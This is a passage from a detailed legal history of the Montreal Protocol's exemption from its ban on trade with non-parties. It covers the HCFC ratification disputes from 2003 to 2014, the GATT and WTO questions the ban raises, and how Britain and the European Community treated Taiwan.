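Suppose a country consumed 1,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and 900 in 1993, which complied with its 1993 limit. If it consumed another 900 tonnes in 1994, it exceeded its new limit of 250 tonnes by 650. But in October 1994 the parties could have found it fully compliant, because they would have judged it on the 1993 figure. The 1994 figure was not due until the following March. A finding based on the previous year's data is therefore a reasonable guide to current compliance while the limits stay the same, but a poor one in the year of a steep cut.

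The Committee may have had some warning, since Victor traces discussion of Poland's possible compliance problems to the report of the meeting of 3 October 1994, at which the Committee drafted decision VI/4. The parties asked Poland and Turkey only for data on what they had already done, not how they intended to meet the next cut. They were more demanding with Belarus a year later. Under UNEP's decision on Belarus, the country agreed to submit a programme for phasing out the chemicals by the end of 1995, and it had to report each year on its progress. It also agreed not to export controlled chemicals to industrial-country parties outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics. The parties would have learned more about the coming year from a similar plan from Poland in 1994 than they did from the 1993 data.

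Applicants had little incentive to volunteer such information. To keep its exemption, Poland had to show that it was still in full compliance, yet it admitted that there was trouble ahead, which could have weakened its case. As a party to the original Protocol, it could use the submissions procedure, under which the Committee usually tried to help a country return to compliance rather than punish it. A state that had never joined the Protocol could not make such a submission.

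Lithuania also ran into difficulty after the Committee had accepted its 1993 filing, one of only four from outside the Protocol that it found satisfactory. By December 1995 the Committee was asking Lithuania for more information about its compliance, and UNEP lists seven recommendations on the country between then and the Committee's twenty-first meeting. Three of them led to decisions by the parties. Lithuania had no exemption by that time, so the parties had not been relying on the Committee's earlier finding.

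Poland's case was shorter. Russia made a further statement on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria and Ukraine, but not Poland. The parties adopted a separate decision on Poland, VII/15, in December 1995. In a study published in May 1996, Victor counted only Belarus, Russia and Ukraine as out of compliance and required to document their plans for returning to it. The Committee asked Poland for more information at its fifteenth meeting, and UNEP records that the matter was on the agenda again at the seventeenth. By then Poland had ratified the London Amendment and no longer needed an exemption for the chemicals it covered. The Committee made one more recommendation on Poland at that meeting, but it did not lead to a decision by the parties, and UNEP lists no others up to 2000.

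## Requests over HCFC trade, 2003 to 2014

The parties next turned to paragraph 8 as the ban on HCFC trade approached. From 1 January 2004, every party to the Beijing Amendment had to stop trading HCFCs with non-parties. Most of the Protocol's parties had not yet ratified that amendment. UNEP's *Decision XVI/1* records that by November 2004, almost a year into the ban, 164 parties had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment and only 84 the Beijing Amendment. So at least 80 parties had ratified Copenhagen but not Beijing. Whether the ban applied to trade with them depended on how the parties interpreted a phrase in paragraph 9.

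### Four readings of "State not party"

Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for a substance if it has not accepted "the control measures in effect" for that substance. This rule had been easy to apply while the limits on each chemical came from one treaty, but the limits on HCFCs came from two. The Copenhagen Amendment limited consumption, and the Beijing Amendment limited production seven years later. A state that had ratified only Copenhagen had therefore accepted the limits on consumption but not those on production.

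The parties' working group, which prepares the annual Meetings, discussed the problem in Montreal in July 2003 but could not settle it, and asked for written comments. UNEP's *Informations communiquées par les Parties sur les incidences de l'entrée en vigueur* (2003) reproduces nine replies, which contain four different answers:

- Brazil, Japan and South Korea thought that ratifying Copenhagen was enough.
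- The European Community, which was a party alongside its member states, thought that a state had to ratify both amendments.
- The United States thought that it depended on whether a state made HCFCs. A producer had to ratify both amendments, but a country that only used HCFCs needed only Copenhagen.
- Argentina thought that it depended on the direction of trade. A state that had ratified only Copenhagen could import HCFCs like any party, but would count as a non-party when it exported them.

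South Korea argued that the formula for consumption includes production, so a limit on consumption already covers production. This is only partly right, because a country that makes 500 weighted tonnes of HCFCs and exports all of them to parties has zero consumption. Under the Copenhagen limit alone, its factories could keep expanding as long as they found foreign customers. Developing countries had no HCFC limits until 2016.

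The Community's main argument was that every reading except its own would allow HCFCs to be resold to countries that had accepted no limits at all. The HCFC trade ban is part of the Beijing Amendment, so it binds only states that have ratified that amendment. A producing country that has ratified both the Copenhagen and Beijing Amendments could sell HCFCs to a country that has ratified only Copenhagen. The buyer, not bound by the ban, could then resell them to a country without limits.

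The European Community's reading was inconvenient for several of its own members. UNEP's *Comments by the Implementation Committee on information received by the Secretariat* (2004) lists the industrial countries that had ratified each amendment by April 2004. Six of the Community's fifteen member states had not ratified the Beijing Amendment, and neither had Latvia or Poland, which joined the Community that May. To address this, the Community recommended paragraph 8 for states subject to the ban and suggested the provisional route of 1992 as a possible precedent.

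The United States based its reading on what countries did, arguing that a country that made no HCFCs and had not ratified the Beijing Amendment was in the same practical position as a producer that had ratified. EPA had already written this reading into its trade rules in January 2003. The United States was not yet a party to the amendment when it submitted its comments. It ratified on 1 October 2003, three months before the ban began. As a producer, it had to ratify under both its own reading and the Community's.

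Argentina made a separate argument about developing countries, whose HCFC limits would not start until 2016. It said no control measures were "in effect" for them before then, so it should not matter whether they had accepted any. Sri Lanka objected that the Community's reading would penalise countries that made no HCFCs and had little to change under the Beijing Amendment. It also warned that most developing countries had no national rules on trade with non-parties, so a strict reading would probably increase illegal trade.

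### Twenty requests

In late August 2003, before the parties had agreed, the Secretariat told all of them that they might be able to use paragraph 8 and asked those interested to send information on their compliance by 28 September. The Secretariat saw the paragraph as a way for some states to keep trading HCFCs until they had finished ratifying.

UNEP reports that twenty parties had asked for a finding by 27 October. Fifteen were developing countries: Argentina, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Cameroon, Colombia, Georgia, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco, Nicaragua, Papua New Guinea, Peru, Sudan and Thailand. The other five, Australia, Belarus, Greece, Kazakhstan and Russia, were on the industrial-country timetable. Seventeen of the twenty were ratifying the Beijing Amendment, and the Secretariat had no information on the plans of Argentina, Belarus and Thailand.

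Another six parties (Bahrain, Brazil, the Czech Republic, Kyrgyzstan, Serbia and Montenegro, and Turkey) told the Secretariat that they were ratifying but did not ask for an exemption. The last steps could take a long time. Turkey's parliament had approved the amendment in June and the law was in the official gazette, but the government still had to publish a ministerial decree and the text.

The Secretariat's table of possible breaches covered seven of the twenty applicants:

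- Cameroon had exceeded its baselines for halons and methyl bromide.
- Mexico had exceeded its baseline for halons.
- Morocco had not phased out hydrobromofluorocarbons.
- Nicaragua and Thailand had exceeded their baselines for methyl bromide.
- Papua New Guinea and Russia had exceeded the methyl bromide limit that did not yet apply to them. Russia's consumption was 46 weighted tonnes, against a baseline of zero.

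None of these problems concerned HCFCs, the only chemicals whose trade was in question. They still mattered under the wording of paragraph 8, but the United States described a narrower test in its comments, as Victor had, which required compliance with the rules "for that substance". Under that test, none of the seven entries would have prevented a finding. If the parties had judged the applicants one by one, they would have had to choose between the two tests.

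They would also have had to rely on a table with at least one serious mistake. It listed Kazakhstan as ratifying the London, Copenhagen and Montreal amendments on 13 May 2003. According to UNEP's *Decision XXVI/13*, Kazakhstan ratified London in July 2001 and the other two in June 2011. The Secretariat's table therefore showed Kazakhstan accepting the HCFC consumption limit eight years before it did.

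The Secretariat's figures for 2002 also did not reliably show whether the industrial countries would comply later, because their HCFC limit fell by 35 per cent on 1 January 2004, the day the trade ban began.

### How the parties avoided individual findings

The parties met in Nairobi from 10 to 14 November 2003. In UNEP's *Decision XV/3*, they agreed by consensus on a single interpretation of "State not party to this Protocol" for trade in HCFCs, combining parts of the competing readings. They neither granted nor refused any of the twenty requests.

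Industrial countries had to ratify both amendments, as the Community had argued. As Argentina had argued, developing countries would not count as non-parties until their own limits began on 1 January 2016. An industrial country that could not ratify in time could avoid being defined as a non-party by filing a declaration with the Secretariat by 31 March 2004. If it updated its data a year later, the declaration would last until the end of the Seventeenth Meeting, in December 2005.

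The interpretation removed the need for fifteen of the twenty requests, including those from six of the seven countries with possible breaches. The parties never had to decide whether Mexico should lose its supply of HCFCs because it had used too many halons. If Sri Lanka was right that most developing countries had no rules on trade with non-parties, many of the fifteen countries would also have struggled to show that they had banned it, as the condition on Article 4 required.

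The declaration was in one respect easier to make than a case under paragraph 8. The state had to certify that it complied with Article 4 and with the control measures up to Article 2G, but not with Article 2H, on methyl bromide, or Article 2I, on bromochloromethane. Russia's 46 tonnes of methyl bromide could have been a problem under paragraph 8 but were irrelevant to a declaration. The state also did not need to have ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. Russia had accepted neither set of HCFC limits, but it could keep trading HCFCs by certifying that it observed them.

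In one respect the declaration required more than paragraph 8 does, because a state had to say that it intended to ratify the Beijing Amendment as soon as possible. A government that kept to every limit but did not intend to ratify could not honestly make the declaration, and would have had to ask the parties for an individual finding.

The parties used the preamble to address the Community's worry about resale. They said they expected parties to trade HCFCs in ways that did not lead to shipments reaching non-parties. They also said they needed to assess whether this happened, but not who would do it. The decision left the first three months of 2004 unclear. The ban applied from 1 January, but a country had until 31 March to file, so an exporter with an order from Greece in February could not tell from the decision alone whether the sale was lawful.

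### Who filed in 2004

Seventeen of the 43 parties on the industrial-country timetable had not ratified the Beijing Amendment by early April 2004. Eight had filed declarations on time: Australia, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Poland, Portugal, Russia and Ukraine. Four of them had also asked for a finding in 2003. Belarus, the only other party on that timetable to do so, did not file a declaration.

The Secretariat's list has "Yes" under Article 4 for all eight governments, but this means only that each had certified its own compliance. UNEP reports that the Implementation Committee considered the papers in Geneva in July 2004 and commented only that the eight "would therefore appear" to fall outside the definition of a non-party, provided they updated their submissions the following March.

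Nine countries had not filed: Austria, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Belgium, Ireland, Latvia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. They now appeared to the Committee to be non-parties for HCFCs. It suggested that they could ask the next Meeting of the Parties for a finding under paragraph 8.

The Committee was unsure how to treat Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Latvia. The European Community had ratified the Beijing Amendment on 25 March 2004, six days before the deadline. If it had the power to ratify on behalf of its member states, they might not need to file anything. Otherwise, Belgium was a non-party for HCFCs even though the Community was a party. Latvia's case raised a further question because it had joined the Community only after the deadline. The Committee set out three scenarios and left the decision to the parties.

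Azerbaijan, Belarus, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had no such body to ratify for them. Belarus, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment either, so under any of the four readings of 2003 they would have counted as non-parties for at least some of their trade.

### Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan

The declarations were due to lapse at the end of the Seventeenth Meeting, in December 2005. Some countries ratified shortly before then, including Ireland, which had not filed in 2004 and ratified on 7 October 2005. The amendment took effect for Ireland on 4 January 2006, according to the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Fourth Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2006).

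Four countries were still not ready, so the parties made their first formal findings under paragraph 8 since the 1990s. UNEP's *Decision XVII/3* covers Belgium, Poland and Portugal, and *Decision XVII/4* covers Tajikistan in almost identical words. Poland had needed exemptions in the 1990s too.

In both decisions the parties expressed regret that the countries would not ratify in time despite their best efforts. Based on the countries' Article 7 data and the Committee's review, the parties found them in full compliance with Article 4 and all the control measures, including those of the Beijing Amendment. UNEP records that the Committee met in Dakar from 7 to 9 December. The exemptions began on 17 December and ran until the end of the next annual Meeting, in 2006.

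This test was stricter than the one for declarations in 2004. Poland and Portugal had to certify compliance only up to Article 2G then, but now they also had to meet the limits on methyl bromide and bromochloromethane. The parties also made the finding themselves, whereas in 2004 they had relied on each government's certificate.

The findings for Belgium, Poland and Portugal also bear on the question the Committee had left open. All three belonged to the Community, which had been a party to the Beijing Amendment for more than a year and a half. They would not have needed an exemption if the Community's ratification had clearly covered its members, and the parties evidently preferred not to rely on the argument that it did.

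Tajikistan's position was different because the Committee had said in July 2004 that the country appeared to be a non-party, and it had no declaration on file by the deadline. If it was a non-party, parties to the Beijing Amendment should not have traded HCFCs with it for most of 2004 and 2005. According to both decisions, Belgium and Tajikistan had notified the Secretariat under decision XV/3 that they were ratifying, so they must have sent their notices after the deadline. Being late did not count against them when they applied under paragraph 8, which sets no deadline.

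The parties made no finding for Kazakhstan, although it had filed in 2004 and had still not ratified.

### The new deadline for developing countries

Developing countries had expected to remain outside the ban until 2016. In 2007, the parties decided to phase out HCFCs faster, which required developing countries to freeze their HCFC production and consumption from 1 January 2013. The 2003 interpretation depended on when their limits took effect, so the parties changed the date from 2016 to 2013 in UNEP's *Decision XX/9* (2008).

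This gave governments about four years' notice. Even so, in 2012 the parties had to exempt Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua, which had all told the Secretariat that they were ratifying the Beijing Amendment. Bahrain, Bolivia and Nicaragua had said the same nine years earlier, in 2003. The parties had accepted such statements in 2003 and 2004 as a sign that the delay would be short.

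The Secretariat had listed Nicaragua in 2003 for excess methyl bromide, but in decision XXIV/2 the parties found it in full compliance. Nicaragua seems to be the only one of the seven whose case the Committee had considered under paragraph 8, since the parties acknowledged that the Committee had not done so for the other six.

The same decision offered other developing countries a declaration that was stricter than the 2004 one. As UNEP shows, a country had to certify that it complied with the control measures up to Article 2I, so excess methyl bromide would have been a problem. The ban on HCFC trade applied to any state that had neither ratified nor obtained one of these two forms of relief.

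The table sets out the requests, declarations and findings from 2003 on.

| Date | States | What they sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Argentina, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Cameroon, Colombia, Georgia, Indonesia, Mexico, Morocco, Nicaragua, Papua New Guinea, Peru, Sudan, Thailand | Finding under paragraph 8 | No finding. XV/3 kept them outside the ban as developing countries |
| October 2003 | Australia, Greece, Kazakhstan, Russia | Finding under paragraph 8 | No finding. They filed declarations in 2004 |
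| October 2003 | Belarus | Finding under paragraph 8 | No finding, and no declaration in 2004 |
| March 2004 | Australia, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Poland, Portugal, Russia, Ukraine | Declaration under XV/3 | Outside the ban until December 2005 if they updated their data |
| December 2005 | Belgium, Poland, Portugal | Finding under paragraph 8 | XVII/3: exempt from 17 December 2005 to the end of the 2006 Meeting |
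| December 2005 | Tajikistan | Finding under paragraph 8 | XVII/4: exempt for the same period |
| November 2012 | Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya, Nicaragua | Finding under paragraph 8 | XXIV/2: exempt from 1 January 2013 to the end of the 2013 Meeting |

The 2013 exemptions ended with the Twenty-Fifth Meeting, held in Bangkok from 21 to 25 October. According to UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2013), the head of the Secretariat said at the opening that only five parties had yet to ratify all the amendments, and urged them to hurry "in order to avoid trade sanctions". Two of the five were Kazakhstan and Mauritania, so at least four of the seven exempted countries had ratified by then.

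The parties had set up an annual procedure for states that needed more time, but the Committee brought no requests under that procedure to the Bangkok meeting. Its six draft decisions concerned breaches by Azerbaijan, France and Kazakhstan, changes to baseline figures, missing data and import licensing. Up to three of the exempted countries may therefore have lost their exemption before they ratified. Any gap was short, because all of them had ratified by November 2014.

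### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan spent longer outside the HCFC rules than any other industrial-country party. When its declaration lapsed in December 2005, it had neither ratified the Copenhagen Amendment nor obtained an exemption. In 2010 the parties noted with concern, in UNEP's *Decision XXII/17*, that it was the only party on the industrial timetable that had not ratified the amendment, and that this prevented it from trading HCFCs with them. They urged it to ratify every amendment so that it could trade.

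It ratified the Copenhagen and Montreal amendments the following June, but not Beijing. Under the 2003 interpretation, an industrial country needed both Copenhagen and Beijing to count as a party for HCFC trade, so the June ratifications did nothing for its HCFC trade. Argentina had objected to this in 2003, arguing that a state would gain nothing by joining Copenhagen if it was still treated as a non-party.

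By this time Kazakhstan could not have obtained a finding under paragraph 8 either, because it would have failed both parts of the test, full compliance and reporting. According to UNEP, it exceeded its HCFC limit in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and in 2011 it also consumed 6 weighted tonnes of methyl bromide when its limit was zero. The Committee asked for an explanation and a plan, but had received no answer when the parties met in Bangkok in 2013. Kazakhstan was also one of nine parties that had not yet sent their latest annual data.

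The excess consumption raises doubt about whether the ban was working. Unless Kazakhstan was making its own HCFCs, it was still importing them in 2011, a year after the parties had said that it could not trade with them. The sellers were either in countries that had not ratified the Beijing Amendment, and so had no duty to refuse, or in countries that were breaking the ban.

In Bangkok, Kazakhstan's representative said parliament would complete the ratification by the end of 2013, but it took until 19 September 2014. The parties then accepted a plan for Kazakhstan to return to compliance with its HCFC limits by 2016.

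Kazakhstan thus regained the right to trade HCFCs as a party about two years before it expected to comply. A non-party has to meet every limit before the parties can exempt it, but a state that ratifies can trade from the start, and the parties deal with any breach through the non-compliance procedure. Ratifying was therefore a much easier way back into the market for a country in Kazakhstan's position. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, had also approved about $6 million to help Kazakhstan meet its limits on chemicals other than HCFCs and methyl bromide.

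A party that exceeds its limits can still lose its supply. North Korea's HCFC production and consumption were above its limits for 2024. According to UNEP, the Committee reminded the country in 2025 that the parties had earlier warned they would consider steps including cutting off its HCFC imports under Article 4 if it did not return to compliance. The parties have to decide to take such a step, whereas the ban on trade with a non-party applies unless they decide to lift it.

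### Mauritania and the end of the HCFC cases

By 1 November 2014, 196 parties had ratified the Beijing Amendment. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties to the Vienna Convention* (2014) names Mauritania as the only party that had not, and the parties urged it to ratify. Mauritania had not applied in 2003 or 2012, and it sent no delegation to the Bangkok Meeting. Any declaration it made in early 2013 would have lapsed that October. Under the parties' interpretation, Mauritania was therefore a non-party for HCFCs, and every other party had a duty not to trade HCFCs with it.

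The amendment was by then almost fifteen years old, and the trade ban had applied for nearly eleven. Until 2013, however, the parties had suspended the ban for every developing country, so it mainly put pressure on the seventeen industrial-country parties that had not ratified in early 2004. By October 2013 all of them except Kazakhstan had ratified, including Belarus and Tajikistan.

### HFCs from 2033

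The next ban to create non-parties will be the one on HFC trade, which begins on 1 January 2033. The Kigali Amendment avoids both problems that the parties had to solve in 2003, so there will be no argument over which treaty makes a state a party for HFCs. It contains the trade ban and the limits on both HFC consumption and production, so a state cannot accept one set of limits without the other. Under the treaty text printed by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, a state also cannot ratify Kigali unless it has already ratified the Beijing Amendment or does so at the same time.

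The HCFC trade ban began twelve years before the limits for developing countries were due to start, so Argentina could say that no control measures were in effect for them. HFC limits, by contrast, began in 2019 for most industrial countries and in 2024 for most developing countries, and will begin in 2028 for the last group of developing countries. All these limits will have been in effect for several years when the HFC trade ban begins, so the parties could not use Argentina's argument to exempt a whole class of countries from it.

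Late ratifiers are likely to be far fewer under the Kigali Amendment than they were for HCFCs. Only 84 parties had ratified the Beijing Amendment eleven months after its trade ban began, while 173 have ratified Kigali more than six years before its ban begins. Governments will also have had just over sixteen years to ratify Kigali when the ban starts, and in slightly less time than that, every party except Mauritania had ratified Beijing. If governments ratify Kigali at a similar pace, the parties may have only a handful of requests to consider under paragraph 8 and could examine each one.

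A government that waits until the last year will have to ratify by early October 2032, because the amendment takes effect for a new party ninety days after ratification. A government that expects to miss that date and wants to avoid a break in supply will need an exemption from the Meeting of the Parties in 2032 at the latest. At the 2032 meeting, its most recent full year of data will be for 2031.

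## Trade law and the case of Taiwan

Paragraph 8 was in the Protocol from the start, years before late ratifiers relied on it. In 1987 the negotiators were writing a trade ban that appeared to break the main rules of world trade. They consulted the secretariat of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered since 1995, about the ban. They probably included the paragraph because of a phrase in GATT's Article XX.

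### The argument from GATT

GATT requires each member to treat every other member's goods as well as it treats those of its most favoured trading partner. It also forbids most bans on imports and exports. A party that buys CFCs from France but refuses them from a GATT member outside the Protocol breaks both rules.

Article XX excuses some measures of this kind, including those "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". But its opening words, known as the chapeau, exclude measures that amount to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail". If two countries make the same cuts in CFCs and publish the same figures, but only one has ratified the Protocol, a government that bans trade with the other is treating them differently only because of ratification. Paragraph 8 gives that government a defence, since in principle it makes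 the ban depend on what a country does about CFCs rather than on whether it has joined.

The 1987 wording covered only imports, which fits this explanation. It could help only non-party producers that wanted to sell to the parties, and these were also the countries most likely to bring a trade complaint. This is weak evidence, though, because non-party buyers did not yet need an exemption.

Ian Fletcher, a British trade official, set out the argument in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a letter of 4 February about Taiwan. He thought the health test was plainly met, given the consequences of ozone depletion. He also argued that a government's policy on CFCs is itself a "condition" under the chapeau, so countries with different policies are not in the same conditions and the parties may treat them differently.

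His reasoning also implied that if the parties banned trade with GATT members that ignored the limits, they would have to ban it with Taiwan too, should its policy be equally lax. Exempting one country that did not comply would discriminate against the others.

Fletcher dealt with the health test too quickly. In a dispute over Thailand's restrictions on foreign cigarettes, a GATT panel had ruled in 1990 that a measure is "necessary" only if the government has no reasonable alternative that is more consistent with GATT. The seriousness of ozone depletion justifies the aim, but it does not show that a particular ban is needed. Banning trade with a country that already meets every limit would do almost nothing for the ozone layer, so the ban is hardest to defend as necessary in the cases that paragraph 8 covers.

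In 1991 another panel had cast doubt on the whole approach by rejecting an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, partly because it read Article XX as covering only animals within the importing country's jurisdiction. GATT's members never adopted the panel's report. The Protocol's parties also had a better case than the United States, because CFCs released anywhere also thin the ozone layer over the importing country.

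### Whether the exemption cures the problem

The most useful test came later, in the Shrimp–Turtle dispute. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which in practice meant requiring trawlers to fit their nets with escape hatches. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, accepted that Article XX could cover a ban that depended on the exporting country's policies. It still ruled against the United States because of how the government had applied the ban:

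- It demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, whatever the local conditions.
- It refused shrimp caught with the hatches if the country of origin had no certificate.
- It had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not with the complainants.
- It gave applicants no hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

The United States kept the law but revised its guidelines, so that a country could qualify with a programme "comparable in effectiveness". Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

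Article 4 is strong on negotiation, because any state could join the talks and the treaty, and the parties set the limits together. It is weaker on flexibility, because paragraph 8 requires full compliance with every control measure. A country that had cut CFCs much faster than the treaty required but exceeded its halon limit by a few tonnes would not qualify for the exception, even if its total damage to the ozone layer was smaller than a party's.

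The procedure is the clause's weakest part. Non-parties that filed data in 1993 had no right to a hearing, received no reasons for the Implementation Committee's verdicts and could not appeal. Myanmar, which belonged to GATT, could have argued that the parties acted arbitrarily by extending Malta's exemption but not Myanmar's, even though Myanmar had better data. The parties' best reply would have been that Malta had asked for more time.

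The need for a new decision each year would be easier to defend than the wait for the next Meeting. American certificates for shrimp were also annual, and the Appellate Body did not object to that. But a state that had begun to comply would still face the trade ban until the Meeting, only because it was not a party.

Paragraph 8 therefore probably makes the ban itself defensible, but it does not protect the parties if they refuse a complying state without good reason or leave it waiting. A WTO panel would look at how they had handled that state's request.

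No government has ever challenged the ban in a GATT or WTO dispute. Hong Kong has notified the WTO of its own ban on trade with non-parties and cited Article XX to justify it, according to the WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.1)*, but nobody rules on such notices. The absence of a case is weak evidence that the ban was lawful, because few governments could have brought one. A complainant would have had to belong to GATT or the WTO, be outside the Protocol or one of its amendments, and prefer a lawsuit to ratifying. Taiwan met the first two conditions from 2002 and could not ratify.

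### A government that could not join

Taiwan governs itself and trades as a separate economy, and its factories now make most of the world's advanced AI chips. But China claims Taiwan as a province. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state and it has no seat at the United Nations, so it could not ratify the Protocol however well it complied.

British officials worked on the problem because Hong Kong, then a British territory, traded CFCs with Taiwan. Most of their papers are in FCO 40/4055, a Foreign and Commonwealth Office file at the National Archives on Hong Kong's international rights and obligations. The Department of Trade and Industry letter of 4 February is in a second file, FCO 40/4034, on relations between Hong Kong and Taiwan.

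In October 1991, the Foreign Office suggested to the governor of Hong Kong that China's ratification already covered Taiwan. Bradley (1991), replying for the Hong Kong government in *Hong Kong and the Montreal Protocol*, wrote that its lawyers could find no treaty in which China had either included or excluded Taiwan when it ratified. He doubted that China would want the responsibility, since it did not control the island and the Taiwanese could put it in breach whenever they liked. He also worried that if Taiwan's allowance of the chemicals formed part of China's, Hong Kong would find it extremely difficult to manage its own trade with China in products containing CFCs.

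Article 4 bans trade with "any State not party to this Protocol". The US State Department had decided by April 1992 to read this literally, and the British had advised Hong Kong to do the same. On this reading, the ban did not apply to Taiwan because it was "not a State and therefore outside the scope of the Protocol", according to a Foreign Office draft, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (12 February 1993).

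Reading "State not party" to exclude Taiwan solved the trade problem but undermined the Protocol's environmental purpose, because parties could trade with Taiwan even if it ignored every limit. Paragraph 8 also refers to a "State not party", so it would not apply to Taiwan either. Barrett (1993), in a legal adviser's minute of 18 January titled *Montreal Protocol*, called the interpretation legitimate but "rather literal", and not fully in accord with the Protocol's environmental objectives. She added that Britain could not adopt it for Hong Kong alone. Under this interpretation, all of Taiwan's trade would be free of the ban.

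### Why the parties made no decision

At the Copenhagen meeting of November 1992, British officials sounded out other governments on two ways to apply the Protocol to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. The parties could take a formal decision under Article 11(4)(j), which lets a Meeting take any additional action that the Protocol's purposes require, or they could agree informally on what Article 4 meant. A formal decision would have let them set conditions. The officials did not suggest using paragraph 8, presumably because a finding about "that State" would have implied that Taiwan was one.

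Both plans failed at the meeting. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), a letter of 18 February to the British mission in Brussels, Taiwan raised the issue in a public statement, which ended any hope of persuading all the parties, including China, for the foreseeable future.

China could not have blocked a decision by itself. Hogwood (1993), in *Montreal Protocol*, advised colleagues on 12 January that the rules of procedure allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The parties could vote at their next regular Meeting that autumn or at a special Meeting, which would be held if any party requested it and a third of the others supported the request within six months.

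She did not expect them to try. The Department of the Environment called China's membership "the jewel in the crown", and she thought the parties would not want to risk losing it. Several European governments had told her that any action should be acceptable to China. She came away from Copenhagen with the impression that trade and political interests outweighed the environmental case, and she concluded that most parties would end up with the American reading.

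The parties had also just agreed at Copenhagen to provisionally exempt non-party states that filed data by 31 March 1993. *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a letter of 29 January from Britain's Department of the Environment, discusses Taiwan on its first page and explains the filing deadline on its second (Nolan and Godfrey 1993). It does not suggest that Taiwan should file, and Taiwan was not among the twenty-three governments that did. Hong Kong was, and the Committee accepted its data. Hong Kong was no more a state than Taiwan, but it had the backing of Britain, which was a party.

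### What Britain wanted

The Foreign Office had commercial reasons for preferring the literal reading, as it wanted to protect Hong Kong's CFC trade with Taiwan and some British-owned production plants on the island. Hogwood admitted in the letter of 18 February that the reading had an "environmental downside", because it took away Britain's leverage. Britain could tell Taiwan that it expected compliance but would have difficulty enforcing it.

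Trade officials reached the same position by reasoning from GATT. Taiwan had applied to join GATT as a separate customs territory, the status Hong Kong already had. According to the WTO, the working party on its application first met on 6 November 1992, less than three weeks before the Copenhagen meeting opened. Fletcher wrote on 14 January that once Taiwan had joined, a ban on trade with it would be "gratuitous (and thus probably GATT-illegal)" if it had adopted the limits. He wanted the literal reading in place first, with firmer measures in reserve in case Taiwan did not cooperate.

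The firmer measures would have had an uncertain legal basis. Under the literal reading, the Protocol created no rights or duties between Taiwan and the parties, as Fletcher acknowledged in February. If Britain later cut off trade, it could not claim that the treaty required it to. It would be acting unilaterally and would have to rely entirely on Article XX for its defence.

There was more time than he expected, because Taiwan did not join the WTO until 1 January 2002 (Morrison, *Taiwan and the World Trade Organization*, 2002). By then the parties had stopped most trade in new CFCs and halons among themselves, and the next ban due was on HCFCs.

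### One missing word in European law

Britain could not act on its reading alone, because European law used different words. The bans in the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 594/91* (1991) applied to "non-Parties", without the word "State". The European Commission told the British that this wording covered Taiwan, though it was willing to consider other views. If the Commission was right, Hong Kong's trade with Taiwan might be lawful under the Protocol while Britain's was illegal under European law.

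Barrett saw that this version could be worse for Taiwan than being treated as a state. The regulation banned trade with any non-party. Only the Protocol's parties could lift the ban, by finding the non-party compliant, and they seemed unable to agree on anything about Taiwan, so the result might be "an unliftable ban". She suggested raising this with the Commission and pointing out that the French versions of the Protocol and the regulation did not differ in the way the English ones did.

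European governments had agreed a common line on Taiwan some weeks earlier, but Davies (1993), of the Foreign Office's Far Eastern Department, described it as "minimalist" in *Montreal Protocol*. The Department of the Environment could not say which countries would support Britain, since few understood the trouble the missing word caused. The department's officials had rung the Commission's environment directorate at least a dozen times to ask about its plans without getting through.

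When the UK Permanent Representation to the European Communities contacted the directorate, it found that industrial companies had been lobbying there too. Its letter of 4 March, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), reported that the Commission would write "State not Party" into the trade provisions of a new regulation. The British government also wanted the Commission and the other member states to agree that Taiwan was not subject to trade controls, and Hogwood asked for a formal written record of any agreement.

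Barrett compared the draft that arrived in June with the Protocol word by word. She found that the four articles imposing the bans now used "any State not party", while Article 12, which copied paragraph 8, still used "non-Party". She proposed correcting Article 12 and defining "State not party" as the Protocol does. On 28 June, in the latest of these papers, the Foreign Office passed her points on for the negotiations.

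Both changes appear in the final text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3093/94* (1994). But Article 13 of the regulation undid most of what Britain had wanted from them, because it applies the trade bans to "any territory not covered by the Protocol" just as they apply to a state that is not a party. Hogwood listed the trade provisions in the June 1993 draft as Articles 8 to 12, so the Council or the Commission seems to have added Article 13 afterwards.

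Article 13 did not name Taiwan, but it fit Taiwan closely. Under the article's own exemption, the Commission could lift some or all of the bans without a finding by the Meeting of the Parties if a territory's authorities met the same conditions on compliance and data as in paragraph 8. China had no part in this process. The Commission had to consult a committee of member-state representatives, and if the committee disagreed, the Council had a month to decide otherwise.

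The table compares the readings.

| Reading | Does the trade ban cover Taiwan? | Who can lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a "State not party" | Yes | The Meeting of the Parties, under paragraph 8 |
| China's ratification covers Taiwan | No, but its consumption counts as China's | No exemption needed |
| Taiwan is not a state (United States, Britain) | No, even if it ignores the limits | No exemption needed |
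| Taiwan is a "non-Party" (the Commission's view of the 1991 regulation) | Yes | Possibly nobody |
| Taiwan is a "territory not covered by the Protocol" (1994 regulation) | Yes | The European Commission |

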